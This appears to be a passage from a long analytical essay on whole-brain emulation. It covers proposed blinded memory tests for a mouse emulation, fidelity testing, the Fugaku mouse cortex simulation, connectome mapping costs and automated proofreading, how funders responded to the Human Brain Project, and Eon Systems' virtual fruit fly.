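Laboratory mice of the same strain are genetically almost identical and live in similar cages, so they may be hard to tell apart. Training can create clear differences. Researchers could train 20 mice to find food in identical-looking mazes, each with ten junctions where the mouse turns left or right. Each mouse would learn a different route, assigned at random from a set of 20 in which any two routes differ at four or more junctions. Training would continue until every mouse made at least nine of the ten turns correctly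 on three days in a row.

A second lottery picks one mouse for scanning. Only an outside referee knows which mouse it was, and the team building the emulation never learns any of the routes. The finished emulation then goes through a simulated copy of the maze 50 times, with no food at the end to teach it the route. Researchers restart it from the same saved state before each run and record which way it turns most often at each junction.

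Suppose the emulation's usual turns match mouse 14's route at nine junctions. The routes differ so much that those turns can't match any other mouse's route at more than seven. The judges name mouse 14, and the referee tells them whether they are right.

The judges would be right by luck one time in 20, or 5%, whatever habits the emulation has. If it always turned left, its turns would still be closest to some mouse's route, but that mouse would be the scanned one only 5% of the time. Counting correct turns alone would be riskier. A model that chose at random would get nine or more of ten turns right in 11 cases out of 1,024, about 1%, but mice don't choose at random, and neither would a faulty emulation.

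A 5% chance of a lucky match is too high for a decision about billions of dollars. Scanning a second mouse would reduce the chance of matching both emulations to the right mice by luck to 1 in 380, and scanning a third would reduce the chance of matching all three to 1 in 6,840. But testing a second memory would cost much less than scanning a second brain. The same 20 mice could also learn which of several odours lead to water, with a separate lottery assigning each mouse a different set. If different judges matched the emulation to a mouse by its odour memory, without knowing the maze result, the chance of getting both matches right by luck would be 1 in 400.

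The experiment needs two controls:

- The 19 living mice should run the maze again after a delay, so that the judges can try to identify them too. If they identify 18, a good emulation ought to pass. If they identify only ten, the mice have forgotten too much for a failure to mean anything.
- Researchers should also run a copy of the emulation with its synaptic strengths shuffled. The judges should do no better than chance with this copy, or information about the route has leaked in from somewhere other than the scan.

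In a looser version of the test, the people who looked after the 20 mice would watch the emulation and say which mouse it is. This is closer to Sandberg and Bostrom's idea that someone should be able to recognise a familiar animal. But the result would depend more on the simulated body, which might not reproduce a limp or an unusual way of holding food.

A pass would be much more informative than a failure. The emulation might fail because the scan missed the memory, but it might also fail because the simulated whiskers felt wrong and the mouse didn't recognise the maze. A pass would be hard to explain unless the scan had captured what the mouse learned. That kind of evidence could persuade the investor in the earlier example, who needed a result about five times as likely if human emulation would succeed as if it would fail.

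### Linssen and Koene's functional tests

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) explains why one test wouldn't be enough. Linssen and Koene work at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, and they assume that human emulation will eventually work. They ask how developers should choose among the many possible versions of an emulation, when more accurate versions usually cost more.

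A computer calculates the state of a brain model in small time steps. Halving the step roughly doubles the computing needed, but if the step is too long, neurons begin firing together when they shouldn't. Developers must also decide how many sections to divide each neuron into, how precisely to store the strength of each synapse, and how much to spend on finding synapses that the tracing software missed. Linssen and Koene point out that missing synapses could erase or distort memories, so the emulation might have a kind of amnesia.

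Nobody can tell in advance which of these simplifications are harmless, particularly since several small errors may combine. Linssen and Koene propose measuring "fidelity", which is how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original's, across a large set of tests. Developers can then look for the design with the highest fidelity their resources allow.

Some of the tests compare patterns of neural activity. They measure how often neurons fire, the time between spikes, how strongly different cells' activity is correlated, and whether particular sequences of spikes recur. Other tests measure the response to an outside stimulus. Linssen and Koene want several such measures because there is no simple way to compare two systems with so many changing parts.

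The remaining tests concern thought and behaviour, and most were designed for people. In the Stroop test, someone sees the word "red" printed in green and must name the ink's colour. A mouse can't do that, but it can do other tests on the list. Linssen and Koene suggest mazes to test navigation, and memory tests in which the subject sees a sample, waits, and then picks the match. They also mention eyesight tests, which researchers have already used to compare detailed and simplified models of the visual cortex.

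A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a more faithful emulation. Linssen and Koene say that the emulation of someone with dyslexia should also have dyslexia. Likewise, if a mouse was timid and bad at mazes, a bold emulation that solved them quickly would have low fidelity. Funders could easily miss this, because an emulation that acts like a clever mouse is more impressive to watch than one that accurately reproduces a mediocre mouse.

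Researchers also need to check that each test is reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated or split into two halves, and valid, meaning that it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Linssen and Koene expect people's personalities and goals to change after uploading, so they suggest testing immediately afterwards, before new experiences obscure errors in the copy. The same would apply to a mouse that suddenly found itself in a simulated cage.

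There is no standard set of tests for a mouse brain emulation and no agreed pass mark, and even a comprehensive set has been described as "necessary, but not sufficient". This is a problem for the claim that a working mouse emulation would trigger large investment in human brain emulation. If a team chooses its own tests after building its emulation, it can announce success based on the tests that went well, and sceptical neuroscientists can point to the others. Funders would have more reason to trust a result if critics had agreed on the tests and the pass marks beforehand.

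Existing models have had little testing of this kind. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* compares 12 landmark simulations on ten biological dimensions and finds that they generally model connections well, but that their behaviour has had limited validation.

### The mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer

Even one of the largest and most detailed simulations of an animal brain does not meet these criteria. In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute, Japan's University of Electro-Communications and several other Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. According to Dueweke (2025), it has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. The model divides each neuron into many sections and tracks the voltage and flow of ions in each one.

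The model's neurons are much more detailed than the 2025 criteria require. But it contains only about 14% of the neurons in a mouse brain, compared with the required 95%. It leaves out the brainstem, the cerebellum and the other regions outside the cortex, which a mouse needs to walk and breathe.

The team built the model with the Allen Cell Types Database and the Allen Connectivity Atlas, which pool measurements from many mice, rather than by scanning a single cortex and copying its synapses. The model's neurons therefore represent cell types, which could be a serious simplification. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* explains that every neuron may behave uniquely because of its arrangement of ion channels. Large simulations depend on the hope that neurons fall into types, so that measurements of one cell can stand in for others.

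Fugaku can perform more than 400 quadrillion operations a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would need only 5 to 10 quadrillion, presumably with much simpler neurons, so a lack of computing power isn't the main reason this model falls short of an emulation. Dueweke doesn't say how long Fugaku takes to simulate one second of cortical activity. A slow emulation could still run in a simulated world slowed to match, but testing it would take longer. At a tenth of normal speed, a five-day learning experiment would take 50 days.

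The announcement describes the cortex in a resting state. It reports no comparison with recordings the team kept back, and no test of stimulation, behaviour or learning. The model has no body and no memories from an individual mouse. It has some of the activity that level 3 of the 2008 scale requires, but only in one part of the brain, and it lacks the complete scan and database of levels 1 and 2. It isn't a partial emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because they require data from a single scanned brain.

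Dueweke calls the model a "virtual copy" of the mouse cortex, which could easily mislead a funder. The researchers are more careful. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, presents it as a technical milestone showing that larger models are achievable, and Tadashi Yamazaki calls it "only the first step". The model may be useful even if it never becomes an emulation, since researchers hope to use it to study how seizures and Alzheimer's disease spread through the network.

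### The "lo-fi" mouse upload

The lo-fi upload from the 2023 workshop, an artificial neural network trained on recordings of a mouse's life, has the opposite strengths. Its proposers would compare the network with the living mouse, at about two years old, on tasks new to both before doing the connectome check.

Comparing the twin and the mouse on new tasks is a good test because a network that had only memorised the recordings would probably fail at them. If both explored an unfamiliar maze the same way, made the same mistakes and learned at the same speed, the twin would have captured something real about that mouse. It might even satisfy an observer looking for level 5 behaviour.

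The connectome check would be harder to interpret. The units in the artificial network needn't correspond to neurons in the mouse, and two networks with very different wiring can behave alike, so a mismatch wouldn't prove that the twin was wrong. Even if the connections between large regions roughly matched, the twin might not have the mouse's memories. Researchers also might not be able to silence the same neuron in both the mouse and the twin, because the twin may have no unit that corresponds to it.

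The budget makes a complete check unlikely as well. The proposed $10 million comes to about 14 cents for each of a mouse brain's 70 million neurons. Reconstructing a neuron cost roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost falling towards $1 by 2030. Even at $1 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $70 million. The proposers would need much cheaper scanning or have to settle for part of the brain.

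The retention test would separate the twin from an emulation if researchers trained the mouse in a room without cameras. If the cameras film the mouse learning its maze, the twin can learn the route from the film. Without that film, the twin would have to guess, unless the mouse's later behaviour on film revealed the route. An emulation made from the brain should still follow the route, because the memory is in the tissue.

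The lo-fi approach could provide better evidence for emulation if its developers added another stage. They could make twins of many mice, scan all their brains and train software to predict each twin from its scan. Then they could scan a mouse that nobody had filmed and see whether the software produced a twin with that mouse's memories. Success would show that a scan alone was enough to make a twin, even if nobody understood how the software used it. The extra stage would need many connectomes, so it would cost far more than $10 million.

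Without that stage, behavioural likeness might still persuade a funder to spend money, but probably not on brain emulation. An employer who wanted a copy of a skilled engineer might decide to record engineers at work and train software on the recordings instead of scanning brains. Someone hoping to survive death would have more reason to reject an imitation, since it could convince his family and still lack every memory he had never recorded or described. He would want evidence that a scan can recover such memories, and the lo-fi mouse wouldn't provide it.

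## Results that would come before a mouse emulation

Researchers would have to solve most of the hard problems of mouse emulation on something smaller first. Investors could learn a lot from that work before any mouse brain ran in software, and some might decide early whether to invest.

### The 2008 sequence

Sandberg and Bostrom set out the results they expected before a mouse emulation. In the first phase, researchers would develop the basic methods. They would need ground-truth models, which are cases with known answers against which they can check a scan or a simulation. They would also have to find out how much detail an emulation needs, simulate one complete cell, and build a simulated body. Two harder tasks in the same phase are showing that images of tissue reveal how its parts behave and compiling a complete inventory of some small nervous system. For the worm, the inventory would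 include the wiring and the electrical behaviour of every cell and synapse.

The second phase begins once researchers can put a piece of tissue into an automated pipeline and get back a model of that piece. From then on, Sandberg and Bostrom expected the work to consist mainly of applying proven methods to larger systems:

1. part of a nervous system, such as a retina
2. *C. elegans*, or another animal in which every individual has the same set of neurons
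3. an invertebrate that learns, such as a snail or an insect
4. a mouse or a rat
5. a larger mammal
6. a human

The order of these results is not strict. Sandberg and Bostrom thought researchers might skip the worm and start with a more complex invertebrate, and they saw no single technology that had to be finished before the others could advance. Because the areas are connected, however, slow progress in one can hold back the others by reducing demand for their results and therefore their funding.

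Sandberg and Bostrom also considered who would pay for each technology. Chip makers and games companies improve processors and virtual worlds for their own reasons. Few people outside emulation need to handle large blocks of brain tissue, scan whole brains at high resolution, or infer a neuron's behaviour from its image. They concluded that these areas need the most support and are the hardest to forecast. These areas are also the most useful to watch, because faster chips would arrive anyway, while a method for predicting what a neuron does from its shape and molecules would remove one of the main reasons to doubt emulation.

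### A validated emulation of a small brain

Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to start with worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, because they can measure far more of what matters in these animals, and do so in the same individual. They can then leave out one detail at a time, such as the direct electrical links between neurons, and see which omissions make the model's predictions worse. With a mouse, they would struggle to tell whether a bad prediction came from a detail left out of the model or from missing data.

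Zanichelli and colleagues expect such a project to show which structures are essential and how much more or better data improves a model. They estimate that it would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Asimov Press estimates a cost of around $100 million for recording and scanning the brains of several insects or young fish on an industrial scale.

The survey also says that validated emulations of small animals would help justify the large investments that mammal emulations require. So the people who expect a mouse emulation to attract funding for human emulation also expect a fish or fly emulation to help attract funding for the mouse.

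#### Why the worm has resisted

Scientists have had a wiring map of *C. elegans* since 1986 but still don't have a working emulation of its 300 or so neurons. Asterisk recounts the attempts. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös modelled the worm's crawling in 1991, and two teams published plans for fuller models later in the decade but never built them. In 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University released a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head. They didn't know the electrical properties of the real worm's neurons, so they used machine learning to find values that produced the right response.

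Two more ambitious projects started around 2011. OpenWorm, an open-source effort by a scattered group of academics and engineers, still exists, but a lack of data has kept it from making much progress towards a whole-brain simulation. David Dalrymple's Nemaload was meant to use light to stimulate neurons in living worms many thousands of times and record what happened. In 2011 he wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020, but he abandoned the project in 2012.

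These researchers couldn't learn from the wiring map how strong each synapse was or how much input a neuron needed before it responded. For decades they could measure such things only by patch clamping, placing an electrode on each neuron by hand, in about three neurons at once. Microscopes can now record many neurons together, but a crawling worm bends and swings its head so fast that software loses track of individual cells. In one of the better data sets, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, a team recorded some 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, capturing about 150 neurons per worm.

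The worm is also hard to model. Most of its neurons seem to send graded signals instead of spikes. They also release neuropeptides, which are small signalling molecules, outside their synapses. Researchers have matched 461 pairs of neuropeptides and receptors, and no simulation includes them. The wiring is also less fixed than people once assumed, since 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

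Recent models have made progress by accepting some of these gaps. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues simulated 136 neurons in detail and connected them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The body zigzagged towards its target as a real worm does. They checked only five of the model neurons against electrode recordings, and they tuned the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of real worms. In the same year, Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology, and could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Predicting 180 time steps, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

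Researchers have not managed to emulate the worm's 300 neurons in 40 years, so a sceptic could reasonably say that the mouse's 70 million are out of reach. The usual answer is that the early projects were small and began before the right tools existed, and that no organisation has ever been set up and funded to emulate the worm. This explains well why the worm took so long, but it is less reassuring about the mouse. The worm projects failed because researchers had a wiring map but too few measurements of what the neurons did, and they expect never to have enough of those measurements for most of a mouse brain.

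#### What a fish or fly would show

The zebrafish may now be the best candidate for an emulation before the mouse. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larval fish as it performed tasks, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. The work took hundreds of attempts and more than $10 million, Asimov Press reports, and the team expected to finish the connectome in 2026. The fly has a finished connectome but still no whole-brain model in which every neuron is active at rest.

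A successful fish or fly emulation would pass the same kinds of test as a mouse emulation. It would predict recordings that weren't used to build it, predict the effects of silencing neurons, and learn in a simulated body. Ideally, the team would then scan a second fish or fly and get similar results without redoing the tuning from scratch.

Even a fish emulation would leave a large gap before a mouse emulation, because a team that can record most of a fish's brain can adjust its model until it fits the recordings. The result would be much more informative if the team also built a model from the scan alone and reported how much worse it was. Asimov Press also expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals, so they would represent a species rather than an individual and wouldn't test whether a scan preserves memories.

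### Predicting function from structure

Recording every neuron in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion measurements a second. The largest recording so far, of a million neurons twice a second, produced 2 million, or one seven-thousandth as many. Faster cameras wouldn't be enough, because they still couldn't image deep neurons. The cortex, where these recordings come from, contains only about 8.6 million of the mouse's neurons, so recording all of it would still miss 88% of them. Electrodes can go deeper, but they damage tissue. The only alternative Zanichelli and colleagues mention is neural dust, a speculative proposal to scatter tiny wireless sensors through the brain.

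Structure-to-function inference is therefore probably the most important result that would come before a mouse emulation. If it fails, a complete connectome and unlimited computing power won't be enough to build one.

The best place to test it in a mammal is the cubic millimetre of visual cortex that the MICrONS consortium recorded and then imaged. The team sampled each neuron six to ten times a second, and the images take up more than a petabyte. By January 2025, proofreaders had verified over 500,000 connections in the block, about 0.1% of the synapses that software has detected there. The block is about 0.2% of the brain.

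#### Models of the mouse visual cortex

Wang and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex. They trained it on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in mice watching films. One part of the network estimates what reaches the mouse's retina, and another tracks its pupils and running speed. A shared core does most of the processing, and a final part converts the core's output into the predicted activity of each recorded neuron. A network with a core trained on eight mice predicted responses to new films more accurately than networks trained on a single mouse. Its artificial neurons also responded most strongly to the same orientations and positions in the visual field as the real ones.

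This is strong evidence that activity in the visual cortex is predictable, but the network learned from activity, not wiring. Researchers who want to add another mouse still have to record its neurons, and the method offers little help with regions they can't record.

The Allen Institute's model of a column of visual cortex, published by Billeh and colleagues in 2020, starts from anatomy and cell physiology. It contains about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones. The team inferred the connection rules from many separate experiments, then adjusted the connections until the firing resembled electrode recordings. The model then reproduced how strongly different kinds of neurons prefer certain orientations. But it didn't match the flow of electrical current through the layers of the cortex when Rimehaug and colleagues (2023) compared the two, and they had to change the connection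 strengths and add feedback from other areas. Many combinations of settings can produce similar firing, so a model with the wrong settings can match one kind of recording but not another.

The most encouraging result comes from flies. Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) built a network of about 45,000 neurons from partial maps of the fly's visual system. They trained it to detect motion in film clips, without fitting it to recordings of fly neurons. Its artificial neurons still came to respond most strongly to the same directions of motion as the corresponding real cells. The result depended heavily on correct wiring and on knowing which synapses excite and which inhibit.

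Researchers can infer how a circuit works from its wiring if they also know what the circuit is for. The fly's visual system is a favourable case because it repeats much the same circuit in hundreds of columns and its task is easy to state. For most of a mouse brain, nobody could specify the task to train a model on.

#### A test that would settle more

In a convincing test, one team would record neural activity in a block of mouse brain and scan the tissue. A second team would receive only the images and molecular labels, and would predict the recordings from them. If its predictions came close to the accuracy limit set by the neurons' own variability, the second team would repeat the test in a different region with the same method, because a method that works in visual cortex may rely on features specific to that region.

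Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a smaller first experiment. Researchers would measure how strongly particular neurons affect one another, expand the same tissue, and map the receptor molecules at those neurons' synapses. They could then look for the smallest set of molecular labels that predicts a synapse's properties. Asimov Press expects such studies to cost tens of millions of dollars as they grow, and calls the approach "surprisingly underexplored" given how much depends on it.

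Success would still leave learning unsolved, because a scan captures the brain at one moment and may not show the rules by which its synapses change. Neuropeptides are also a problem, because studies have identified between 500 and 850 peptides in the mouse brain and researchers have sensors for only a few.

### A complete mouse connectome

Mapping a whole mouse brain looks more achievable than recording one, because dead tissue can be imaged slowly. A 2023 Wellcome Trust report, summarised by Asimov Press, estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and keep 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Human proofreading to correct the map would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues give a lower figure for proofreading, upwards of $1 billion, but on either estimate it would cost several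 times as much as imaging.

Proofreading is slow because neurons are long and thin. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images if the sections are 20 nanometres apart. Software that made one mistake in every 50,000 images would still lose track of such an axon once on average. A large mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread, compared with half an hour or less for a fly neuron.

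#### Cost per neuron

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen greatly in small animals, but in the mouse it still has much further to fall. The figures come from Asimov Press and are partly rough estimates.

| Project or target | Cost per neuron |
|---|---|
| First worm connectome, 1986 | about $16,500 |
| Recent work on small animals such as flies | about $100 |
| Rodents, proofreading alone | about $1,000 |
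| Needed for a mouse connectome at about $1 billion | $10 |
| Needed for a human connectome at about $1 billion | $0.01 |

Proofreading 70 million neurons at $1,000 each would cost $70 billion, far more than Wellcome's total, which works out at $100 to $300 per neuron. The difference is probably partly because people quote costs for large cortical neurons with elaborate branches. About three-quarters of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells that should be cheaper to trace.

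#### What automated proofreading has changed

In 2025, Google Research released PATHFINDER, an AI system that generates many ways of joining fragments of neurons and then identifies which results look like real cells. According to its developers, it increases proofreading throughput 84-fold, to about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that means an hour of a person's time, proofreading a mouse brain of 440 mm³ would take about 6.5 million hours. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreading, this would cost $65 million. Without the 84-fold improvement, it would cost about $5.5 billion, close to the bottom of Wellcome's range.

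This would remove the largest item in the budget, which explains why Asimov Press now thinks $100 million and five years might be enough for the first mouse connectome, although elsewhere in the same essay it estimates the low hundreds of millions. Both estimates assume that automated proofreading works as well on a whole brain as it has so far on small samples. The 84-fold figure comes from a preprint that used unusually good images, and Zanichelli and colleagues say other researchers still need to validate it on other data.

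Finished projects have reported smaller gains. *Autoproof* (2025) describes software trained on proofreaders' past decisions, which its developers applied to a million loose fragments in the map of a male fly's nervous system. It made 200,000 joins that were reliable enough to accept without human review. That saved about four person-years but raised the completeness of the wiring by only 1.3 percentage points. Other programs apply fixed rules about what neurons look like. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), which tests whether large language models could do the proofreading, warns that such rules can fail when the data are irregular.

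E11 Bio, a non-profit, is trying to make tracing easier by labelling the neurons. Its researchers use viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins, and each neuron makes a random combination of them that serves as a barcode. Software can then recognise a neuron on the far side of a damaged section. In mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour. There are at most about 262,000 combinations, so roughly 270 neurons in a mouse brain would share each one, though this matters little if they are far apart. Getting the barcodes into every neuron is a bigger problem, because a leading virus for delivery through the bloodstream reaches only 5% to 20% of the brain's cells.

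#### BRAIN CONNECTS in late 2026

BRAIN CONNECTS, the US programme described earlier, is about three years into its five-year term. It aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Its Harvard-led project apparently lost its federal support in early 2025. Another of its projects, at the Allen Institute, aims to image up to 10 mm³ of the circuit that links the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus, and received about $6.1 million in its first year.

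Each of the two samples would be about ten times the size of the MICrONS block, and in September 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues said work on both was continuing. A finished sample would show whether costs fall as volume grows. But the programme has no commitment to pay for a whole brain, and the loss of support for one of its largest projects makes the 2033 target look optimistic.

A mouse connectome should be accurate enough that independent checkers can pick neurons at random from every region, trace them by hand and find few errors. Releasing an exabyte of images wouldn't be enough. Even an accurate map of one brain couldn't show which connections vary from mouse to mouse. The history of worm research suggests that investors shouldn't treat a connectome as most of an emulation.

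### An automated pipeline from tissue to model

Several teams have automated parts of the pipeline that Sandberg and Bostrom described, but nobody has combined them. The LICONN method is one of the more promising starts. Tavakoli and colleagues (2025) expanded mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction and used a standard light microscope to image around 0.001 mm³ of it in 6.5 hours. Software traced the neurons and people corrected the result. The team also trained a neural network to predict where certain synaptic proteins are from the structural images alone, which could reduce the number of labels a larger project needs.

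At that speed, one microscope would take about 330 years to image a mouse brain, and 65 would take five years. These figures don't include preparation or breakdowns, but the microscopes are fairly cheap and faster ones exist. Imaging no longer looks like the step most likely to stop the project.

Turning a map into a running model can also be quick if the neurons are as simple as those in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. More realistic mouse neurons would need many more settings, which software can't yet infer from a scan. A pipeline for mouse tissue therefore depends on structure-to-function inference, unless its developers accept simple neurons and hope that the missing details don't matter.

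Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the retina as a promising system to study because it is accessible, well understood and not too complex. Researchers could record how several retinas respond to light, put each one through the pipeline, and compare the resulting models with the recordings. Ten accurate models in a row, each finished in a few weeks, would be much stronger evidence that the pipeline works than a single one, which might be accurate only because experts spent months adjusting it.

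A working pipeline would be the strongest early evidence that money could buy the rest of human emulation. Funders could pay for more microscopes and computers with some confidence about what they would get. However, the pipeline might not work on larger brains. Technicians usually cut brains into slices about a millimetre thick before processing them, which becomes harder as brains get bigger, and axons that cross many slices have to be lined up again afterwards. Success with a piece of retina also wouldn't show whether an emulation of a whole brain keeps what the brain has learned, because the retina has a simple input and no memories worth preserving.

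### Signals to watch

These results would persuade some investors earlier, so a working mouse emulation would have less effect than the trigger claim assumes. The investor in the earlier example gave human emulation a 5% chance of success and needed 21% to fund it. Suppose that a good demonstration of structure-to-function inference triples the odds. The investor's estimate rises to about 14%, and a working mouse would need to multiply the odds by only 1.7 instead of five. If the pipeline had also succeeded by then, the investor might fund human emulation before a mouse emulation worked.

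Some developments will attract more attention than they deserve as evidence. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. According to Asimov Press, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. The simulation was a useful test of computers, but it is almost no evidence of whether anyone can copy a brain.

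News about funding doesn't show that emulation works either, but it is relevant to the claim that a mouse emulation would trigger large investment. If large sums go into human emulation before anyone has emulated a mouse, something else was the trigger.

| Signal | What it bears on | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| A fish or fly model predicts the effects of silencing neurons, in experiments its builders hadn't seen | Feasibility | The model probably has the right mechanisms, at least in a small brain |
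| A model of a whole fly brain is active at rest and learns a new task | Feasibility | The plasticity rules are good enough for simple learning |
| A team predicts recorded activity in mouse cortex from dead tissue alone | Feasibility | The step that most of the mouse brain depends on can work |
| The same method succeeds in a second brain region without changes | Feasibility | The method may extend to regions that nobody can record |
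| Researchers map 10 mm³ of mouse brain and publish error rates from random checks | Feasibility of mapping | Tracing works at ten times the previous scale |
| A finished mouse project reports $10 or less per neuron, with all costs included | Feasibility of mapping | A whole mouse connectome is affordable at about $1 billion |
| A pipeline models ten tissue samples in a row without expert adjustment | Feasibility | Much of the remaining work is a matter of scale |
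| A government or donor announces a mouse brain programme | Spending | Somebody will pay for the attempt, whatever its chances |
| An emulation company raises a large sum | Spending | Its investors may want AI or medical products along the way |
| A laboratory buys dozens of microscopes | Spending | Imaging will speed up, but inference from the images may not |
| A simulation sets a record for the number of neurons, without a connectome | Publicity | Computers have improved |
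| A film shows a simulated animal walking, like the fly of March 2026 | Publicity | It means little until scrambling the brain model's connections spoils the walk |

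## How funders have responded to earlier brain simulations

If large funders avoid human brain emulation mainly because they doubt it can work, better demonstrations should bring in more money. Nobody has emulated a mouse brain, so the best available test is how funders have responded to lesser results. The largest sum promised so far for simulating a human brain came when researchers had demonstrated very little.

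### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with a supercomputer from IBM. His first goal was to simulate a cortical column, a tiny cylinder of a rat's cortex. By 2008 his team had a model of one column, with about 10,000 neurons, and by 2011 they had joined 100 columns. The Swiss government became the main funder and paid around 20 million francs a year in the project's later phases.

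Markram's promises grew much faster than his models. In a 2009 talk, he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. In January 2013, the European Commission chose his next venture, the Human Brain Project, as one of two research "flagships", each of which could expect up to €1 billion over ten years from the EU and other partners. Markram's best-known goal was to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer, but the plan also covered medicine and new kinds of computer.

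The largest model his team had reported by then had about a million neurons, or one for every 86,000 in a human brain. They had built it from measurements pooled across many rats, and it had no body and no memories. It simulated some cortex, far below the levels that count as emulation on the 2008 scale. The team didn't publish a full account of its method in a journal until October 2015, more than two years after the Commission made its choice. That paper described a model of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex.

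One reason it could do so is that the Commission had already set aside the money for a competition between very large projects. There were six finalists, and graphene research won the other prize. Markram only had to persuade the judges to prefer his project to a handful of others. The claim that a mouse emulation would trigger large investment requires something closer to persuading funders to spend a billion euros they would otherwise have kept.

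In July 2014, more than 150 scientists sent the European Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the Human Brain Project, and about 800 people eventually signed it. The immediate cause was a plan to drop research on cognition from the project's core. The signatories also complained about how the project's leaders ran it, and many neuroscientists thought it far too early to simulate a whole brain. In March 2015, a mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. It concluded that the project's leaders and the Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, and that the project had lost scientific credibility as a result. Henry Markram lost his leading role, and the project turned towards building tools for other researchers.

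The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023, having cost about €600 million, of which around €400 million came from the EU. Its researchers had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, computers with brain-inspired chips, and personalised brain models that French hospitals were testing to guide epilepsy surgery. They had not simulated a human brain neuron by neuron. It's hard to say how much of the project's €400 million funding shortfall was due to the protest, because the EU was also losing interest in flagship research projects.

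#### The damage to credibility

Participants in the 2023 workshop on emulation thought the Human Brain Project had done lasting damage. The Foresight Institute's record of the meeting calls the project "credibility-damaging" and suggests that it may limit public understanding of emulation. The Institute also lists "historical setbacks" as one reason neuroscientists are sceptical, without specifying them.

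This is fairly thin evidence. Most of the participants were already interested in emulation, and they didn't survey funders or neuroscientists. The record's description of the project as "billion dollar" also fits what its backers promised better than what they spent. The US government launched BRAIN CONNECTS in the same year as the workshop, so the European project hadn't put public funders off connectomes. But it may well have put them off funding anyone who offers to simulate a whole brain by a fixed date, which is roughly what a mouse programme would have to do.

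The project shows that a government can commit a very large sum without any working emulation. Because of it, a mouse team would also start with less goodwill than Markram had in 2013, and might need a stronger result to get the same money.

### Eon's virtual fruit fly

A more recent demonstration reached a much larger audience on a much smaller budget. In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to groom itself, and eats. Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, then described the fly as "a real uploaded animal" in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026). He had spoken at the 2023 workshop about the computing needed for a human brain, and the advisers he thanks include Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who made much of the early case for emulation.

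#### What Eon connected

The fullest description is Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which the company published two days after Andregg's announcement. The team mostly combined existing models. The brain is the whole-brain model from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which connects simple spiking neurons according to the FlyWire connectome. Philip Shiu now works at Eon. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly with 87 joints and a shape based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

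When virtual dust settles on the fly's antennae, the software activates the touch neurons that dust would stimulate in a real fly, then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds. If the neurons that command grooming become active, a separate controller moves the forelegs over the antennae. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, its new position changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

A real fly's brain controls its body through more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands out of the brain. Eon uses only a handful of them. DNa01 and DNa02 steer, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and a few others start grooming. The motor neuron MN9 drives feeding. The team set by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. They compare this to driving a car, where someone who knows the positions of the wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot without simulating the engine.

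The walking comes from a controller that other researchers trained to imitate real flies. A living fly controls walking with about 15,000 neurons in its ventral nerve cord, the insect version of a spinal cord, and the FlyWire map doesn't include them. The video also shows activity from a model of the fly's visual system, but Eon's team calls this somewhat "decorative" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

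The new part of Eon's fly is a feedback loop. In the 2024 model, signals went in at the sensory neurons and came out at the motor neurons, but the output didn't affect what the model sensed next. Eon's fly can turn, taste something different as a result, and turn again. This is useful engineering, and a mouse emulation would need something like it.

#### What the 91% measures

Andregg says that the fly has "91% behavior accuracy" but doesn't define the term. The number matches the brain model's overall score in the 2024 paper, from before anyone had connected the model to a body. The technical post gives no accuracy figure for the fly with a body. A reader who has just watched the video will probably assume that 91% of what the virtual fly does matches what a real fly does.

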